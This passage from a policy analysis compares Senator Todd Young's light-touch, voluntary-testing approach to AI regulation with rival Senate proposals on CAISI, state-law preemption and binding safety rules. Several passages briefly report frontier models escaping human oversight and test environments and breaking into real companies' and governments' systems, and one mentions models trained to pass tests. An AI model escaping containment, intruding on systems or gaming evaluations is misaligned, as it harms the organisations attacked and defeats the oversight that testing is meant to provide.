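In a Semafor exclusive, Gold reported that Young had requested formal discussions with AI developers and cyber experts to help the council understand threats to national security. Young's own press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes "recurring discussions", and its title refers to talks on emerging threats. Semafor's headline said that he was pressing the White House for "more AI oversight", but such meetings would be oversight only in a loose sense. Officials might learn about a dangerous capability sooner, though the meetings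 alone would not let them inspect a model or delay its release.

The request fits what Young told a16z about studying a danger before limiting the technology. Regular meetings would be better than occasional ones, because a briefing on frontier models can go out of date within months. But the government would still depend on what developers chose to tell it.

Two months later, Cantwell and Mike Rounds made a more specific request, though it too was mostly for cooperation and guidance. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), they urged the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force to bring together developers, cybersecurity companies, infrastructure operators and federal agencies. They wanted NIST to produce guidance and evaluation methods for AI tools that defend computer systems, and the federal cybersecurity agency to speed up the use of those tools. The senators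 pointed out that AI can find weaknesses in software faster than many organisations can fix them, and that individual companies cannot solve this problem alone.

### When a developer refuses a test

Eight days before Young's letter, 20 organisations and five individuals asked Senate leaders for much more. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), called for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits of advanced models. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and several AI safety groups. They cited incidents that summer in which models had escaped human oversight, and said companies had not been fully open about them. They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

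This is a serious problem for Young's approach, because the models that most need outside testing may be the least likely to get it. A developer that expects to do well has every reason to take a voluntary test and publicise the result, but one that suspects its model is dangerous, or is racing a competitor to release it, has reason to refuse, delay or offer a weaker version. The signatories also wanted models examined before companies deploy them internally, where the public may not know they exist.

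The reply is that the government first has to know how to test these models. A mandatory test that measures the wrong thing could give false reassurance, and companies would have a strong incentive to train their models to pass it. In statements accompanying the 2026 bill, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called CAISI the government's "core in-house capacity" for evaluating frontier systems, and Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said CAISI's British counterpart had ten times the staff and funding. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, argued in June 2026 that the capacity to evaluate and monitor frontier AI would become more critical as industries adopted the technology. He wanted the administration to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*).

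A measuring body could also make the government's existing efforts more predictable. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards for judging national security risks were opaque, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office. With published benchmarks, companies would at least know what the government was looking for.

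These are good arguments for building up CAISI but weaker ones for leaving everything else voluntary. Congress could require developers to give CAISI access to their models now, and decide later which results should block a release. Some supporters of Young's bill have long seen it as a first step. When he and Cantwell introduced it in 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #34* said it would help pave the way for laws requiring safety tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI both endorsed the 2026 version and signed the September letter asking for binding standards.

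Waiting was also easier to defend in April 2024 than it is now. In the more than two years since, Congress has not written CAISI into law, and the models have become much more capable. Cruz, who resisted the first bill, has begun working with Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune on legislation about catastrophic risks, Semafor reported. Young told a16z that study should come before costly limits, but he did not say what the government would have to find for him to support such limits.

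## Where Young stands among Republicans and in bipartisan talks

Young, Cruz and Thune all favour light-touch regulation of AI, meaning few and limited rules so as not to slow innovation, but they use the idea to support different policies. Cruz would excuse some companies from existing federal rules, Thune has proposed new rules for the riskiest uses of AI, and Young would mostly enforce the rules that already exist.

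### Cruz's waivers and Thune's rules of the road

Cruz published his plan in September 2025. It includes a "regulatory sandbox", in which AI companies could request temporary waivers from federal rules in order to experiment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025). The waivers could last a decade, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, writes that companies could ask to suspend any federal rule they identify as an obstacle to developing or deploying AI. Cruz's main reason for the plan is that the United States is in a race with China.

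If an old safety rule fits badly with a new AI product, Cruz would let the company apply for an exemption, while under Young's approach the agency or Congress would fix the rule for everyone. Cruz's waivers also conflict with Young's preference for technology-agnostic law, since a competitor that did the same job without AI would still have to obey the rule. But a company may get a waiver much sooner than Congress could pass a law, and Young has said more about finding missing rules than about removing bad ones.

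Thune's model for AI policy is the internet, which he argued in *Rules of the Road for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) grew so fast largely because the government did not burden it with heavy regulation. He was nonetheless promoting a bill with binding rules. It would have required large internet platforms to tell consumers when they use generative AI to create content, and it would have set standards for AI that makes high-impact decisions, for example in health care. Thune presented the bill as a way to protect people from serious dangers while heading off a "knee-jerk reaction from Washington to overregulate". It would have required more of companies than Young's Future of AI Innovation Act, which relies on voluntary standards.

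### Licences, lawsuits and federal tests

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted much more. In September 2023 they published a framework for an independent oversight body that would license companies developing the most sophisticated general-purpose models. In 2025 they proposed a federal testing programme in the Energy Department to assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents". Roll Call reports that these could include loss of control over a system, a foreign adversary turning it into a weapon, or serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. These risks are much broader than the security threats Young usually talks about.

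Hawley thinks AI companies "do whatever they want" while workers and other individuals bear the danger. He is particularly worried about children, and complained that companies had faced no consequences for chatbots that told children how to kill themselves. He has co-sponsored a bill by Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, to make AI companies liable under product safety laws. Blumenthal wants Congress to act early because it failed to do so with social media.

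Thune and Blumenthal draw opposite lessons from much the same history. Both arguments are weaker if Young is right that AI is not an extension of social media.

Durbin's bill is closer to Young's approach than licensing is, because it would extend existing product liability law to AI. If courts doubted that this law covers AI, that would be the kind of gap Young wants Congress to fill.

The table compares the senators on four questions. The moratorium in the table was a 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

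| | New agency | Binding rules for frontier models | State laws | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Prefers experts in existing agencies | None in his bills | One federal standard with narrow exceptions | Wants much more; voted for the CHIPS and Science Act |
| Cruz | None in his 2025 plan | Negotiated over a draft in 2026 | Championed the moratorium | Voted against the CHIPS and Science Act |
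| Thune | None in his 2023 proposal | Negotiated over a draft in 2026 | Wants a solution that "preserves states' rights" | Voted against the CHIPS and Science Act |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Proposed an oversight body in 2023 | Proposed licensing in 2023 | Hawley opposed the moratorium | Blumenthal voted for the CHIPS and Science Act, Hawley against |

The CHIPS vote is an imperfect measure of support for research, because the act also subsidised chip manufacturers and a senator could have objected only to the subsidies. But Young stands out among these Republicans for how much his approach relies on public money. At a CSIS event in January 2026, he said that federal research spending can "de-risk" a technology until private companies are willing to invest, and can also produce breakthroughs that benefit the whole economy, according to Nextgov/FCW. Cantwell, who spoke at the same event, agreed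 that science needs steady public funding.

### The state-law moratorium

A senator who wants a light touch on AI, with few federal rules, still has to decide whether states may write their own. In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on states enforcing their laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, according to Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Republicans put the ban in President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's version, released in June, made compliance a condition of receiving money from a federal broadband programme.

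Cruz called the moratorium "very sound policy" and said states such as California might adopt a "heavy-handed, nanny state approach" that would cripple American leadership in AI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Democrat Cantwell, Republican Blackburn voice opposition to 10-year moratorium*. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 sessions. Most such bills never become law, but a company that sells nationwide may have to track them all in case they pass.

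Young's co-sponsors on the Future of AI Innovation Act, Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, helped lead the opposition to the moratorium. Cantwell said that 24 states had passed AI laws in 2024 "to fill the gap while we are waiting for federal action", and that the moratorium would leave hundreds of millions of Americans vulnerable. Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, warned that it would invalidate his state's law against fabricated sexual images.

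In MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, Blackburn's main objection is that Congress can't block state laws until it has passed overriding laws of its own, such as her Kids Online Safety Act and a framework for online privacy. She warns that the moratorium could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

By the time the Senate voted, the ban applied only to states that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, according to Insurance Journal (2025), so Young voted to remove it. Young does not appear to have explained his vote.

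The vote is weak evidence of what Young thought about the moratorium. Cruz had championed it among his colleagues, but he also voted to strike it and soon promised to bring the idea back. The Center for American Progress attributes the lopsided result to how senators had to write the moratorium to fit the rules for budget bills, and warns against reading it as opposition to a ban on state laws. By the final vote the measure had clearly lost, so a senator who liked the idea had little reason to vote to keep it.

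### One standard, with exceptions

The White House kept pushing for a ban. In late 2025, Thune doubted a new moratorium could pass and said the administration was working with members of Congress on something that "preserves states' rights", according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. That December, President Trump signed an executive order to identify state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome and withhold certain federal funds from the states that have them. The order exempted some subjects, including child safety.

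A few weeks later, at the January CSIS event, Young told Nextgov/FCW that he favoured a federal standard because the Constitution makes Congress responsible for commerce between states. But he recognised that, "as a practical matter", the standard might have to accommodate "narrow areas of state concern", such as the deepfake laws that some states have passed. That exception would protect laws like the one Brown was worried about, but probably not state laws that set general safety rules for AI developers, which are the kind companies most want Congress to override.

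Young's practical argument for one standard is that companies will keep spending "massive amounts of money" on AI only if they have some certainty about the future. Without it, they cannot work out their hurdle rate, the lowest expected return at which a project is worth the risk. Suppose an investor would normally finance a data centre expected to earn at least 10% a year, but wants 15% if several states might restrict what the centre's customers can do. A data centre expected to earn 12% would then go unbuilt, even if no state ever passed a restriction.

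This is plausible, but it supports settled rules more than light ones. Investors could plan around a strict licensing system if they knew its terms and expected them to last. Young's gap-filling is less predictable, because Congress and the agencies would add rules whenever they found a harm that existing law did not cover. His exceptions would also create some uncertainty, since companies and states would argue over which state concerns count as narrow.

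A federal standard is also hard to reconcile with an approach built on existing law. If the standard mostly restated that existing federal law applies to AI, Congress would be overriding state laws and replacing them with almost nothing, which was a major complaint about the moratorium. If the standard had substantial new rules, Congress would need to define AI and write the sort of broad AI law that Young has avoided. States are also good at finding gaps in existing law, as they showed with deepfakes.

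The two ideas fit together better if Congress overrides state law only on the development of frontier models. Few older laws deal with how a company tests a model before release, and a developer can't easily build a different version for each state. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. The Great American AI Act, the House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes close to this division by overriding state laws on AI development for three years. Young's January remarks would be compatible with that, but he did not say which areas he would leave to the states.

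Young also did not say whether his standard would be a minimum that states could exceed. His talk of narrow exceptions suggests that, in most areas, they could not. The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) instead asked Senate leaders in a September letter for a strong federal floor that states could build on, and said Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

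By 2026 the main disagreement was over what should replace the state laws. In March the White House asked Congress to override them without creating a new rulemaking agency, under a plan that would also shield developers from lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Blackburn released a draft the same month that would override conflicting state laws, consistent with her demand that Congress legislate first. The Washington Legal Foundation counts both Young and Cantwell as supporters of a uniform federal standard. But Cantwell opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, and by September she was also arguing against light-touch regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

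### The draft from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

In September 2026 Thune and Cruz, the two Republicans who had most prominently called for light-touch AI regulation, were negotiating a bill stricter than any of Young's. They were working with Amy Klobuchar on rules for the most capable models, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of some models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge such a decision in federal court.

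Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and to send government auditors to test its products. Thune said Congress could guard against the most serious threats without harming the country's ability to stay ahead in the AI race.

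A power to block releases differs slightly from licensing because a developer could release a model unless the government stepped in. The difference shrinks if the government routinely tests models before release, since a developer would be unwise to launch one while officials were still examining it. Negotiators were still working out how much power the government would have, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that no text had been published.

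Parts of the draft would suit Young. It would override state laws only on certain risks, such as someone using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon, so state deepfake laws would probably survive. Its duty of care is an old legal idea that courts apply to many kinds of conduct. But Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" precautions. Young thinks Congress has to write clearer laws now that Chevron deference is gone, so he would have grounds to ask for a tighter definition.

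It is unclear whether Young supports the draft. Neither Reuters nor Roll Call named him among the negotiators or gave his view of it. The Senate roadmap he signed left room for mandatory evaluations, but in his letter to Marco Rubio, written during the talks, he asked only for discussions.

Other Republicans were much less willing to legislate. Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-regulate", and Tillis wanted industry to devise rules, some of which Congress might later write into law. President Trump said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and offered this as a reason to pass nothing. Young similarly claims that most harmful uses of AI are already illegal, but he starts from existing law to find out what Congress still needs to pass.

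On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the negotiations had stalled, and it was unclear whether there would be any bipartisan bill before the November elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

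### Young's partners ask for more

Some of the Democrats who work with Young want to go further than he does. Mark Kelly, his co-sponsor on the bill for an AI security playbook, published a plan in 2025 for a fund that leading AI companies would pay into. Part of the money would go to retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI. Roll Call reported that the plan might also require government agencies to test products before release by deliberately trying to make them fail or misbehave, a practice called red-teaming.

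Cantwell's requests have grown too. On 13 October 2026 she and Mike Rounds, another member of the Senate's original group of four, wrote to two senior White House officials about frontier models that had escaped their test environments and broken into the systems of real companies and governments. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that they wanted the Commerce Department's testing centre, apparently CAISI under another new name, to lead work on measurable safety and security standards. These would cover models that developers test and use internally as well as the ones they release.

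The two senators also wanted the centre, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to test models for dangerous abilities, and to open this work to universities and other qualified outsiders. Developers now largely choose who examines their unreleased models, and an outside test is less reassuring when the company picks the tester and controls what the public hears. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in September that his group had investigated one hacking incident at OpenAI's invitation, and that nondisclosure agreements limited what its researchers could discuss.

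The letter builds on the institution at the centre of Young's bill, and he could support much of it without changing his approach if companies could still refuse the tests. The letter does not name him, and his view of it is unclear. Cantwell also published a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill, which would ban superintelligence and create what PBS News calls a Department of AI, is much further from anything Young has proposed. It is unclear whether Young has responded to it, but he would be very unlikely to vote for it. A department goes well beyond the central body he was willing to discuss with Michael Bennet in 2024, and a ban would rule out the benefits he fears losing to overregulation.

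Senate Democrats are now debating how to put guardrails around AI quickly in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. One option is a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Young's view of a select committee is also unclear. It could replace the separate hearings he disliked, but he wanted the existing committees to write the laws, since they already oversee the agencies that would have to enforce them.
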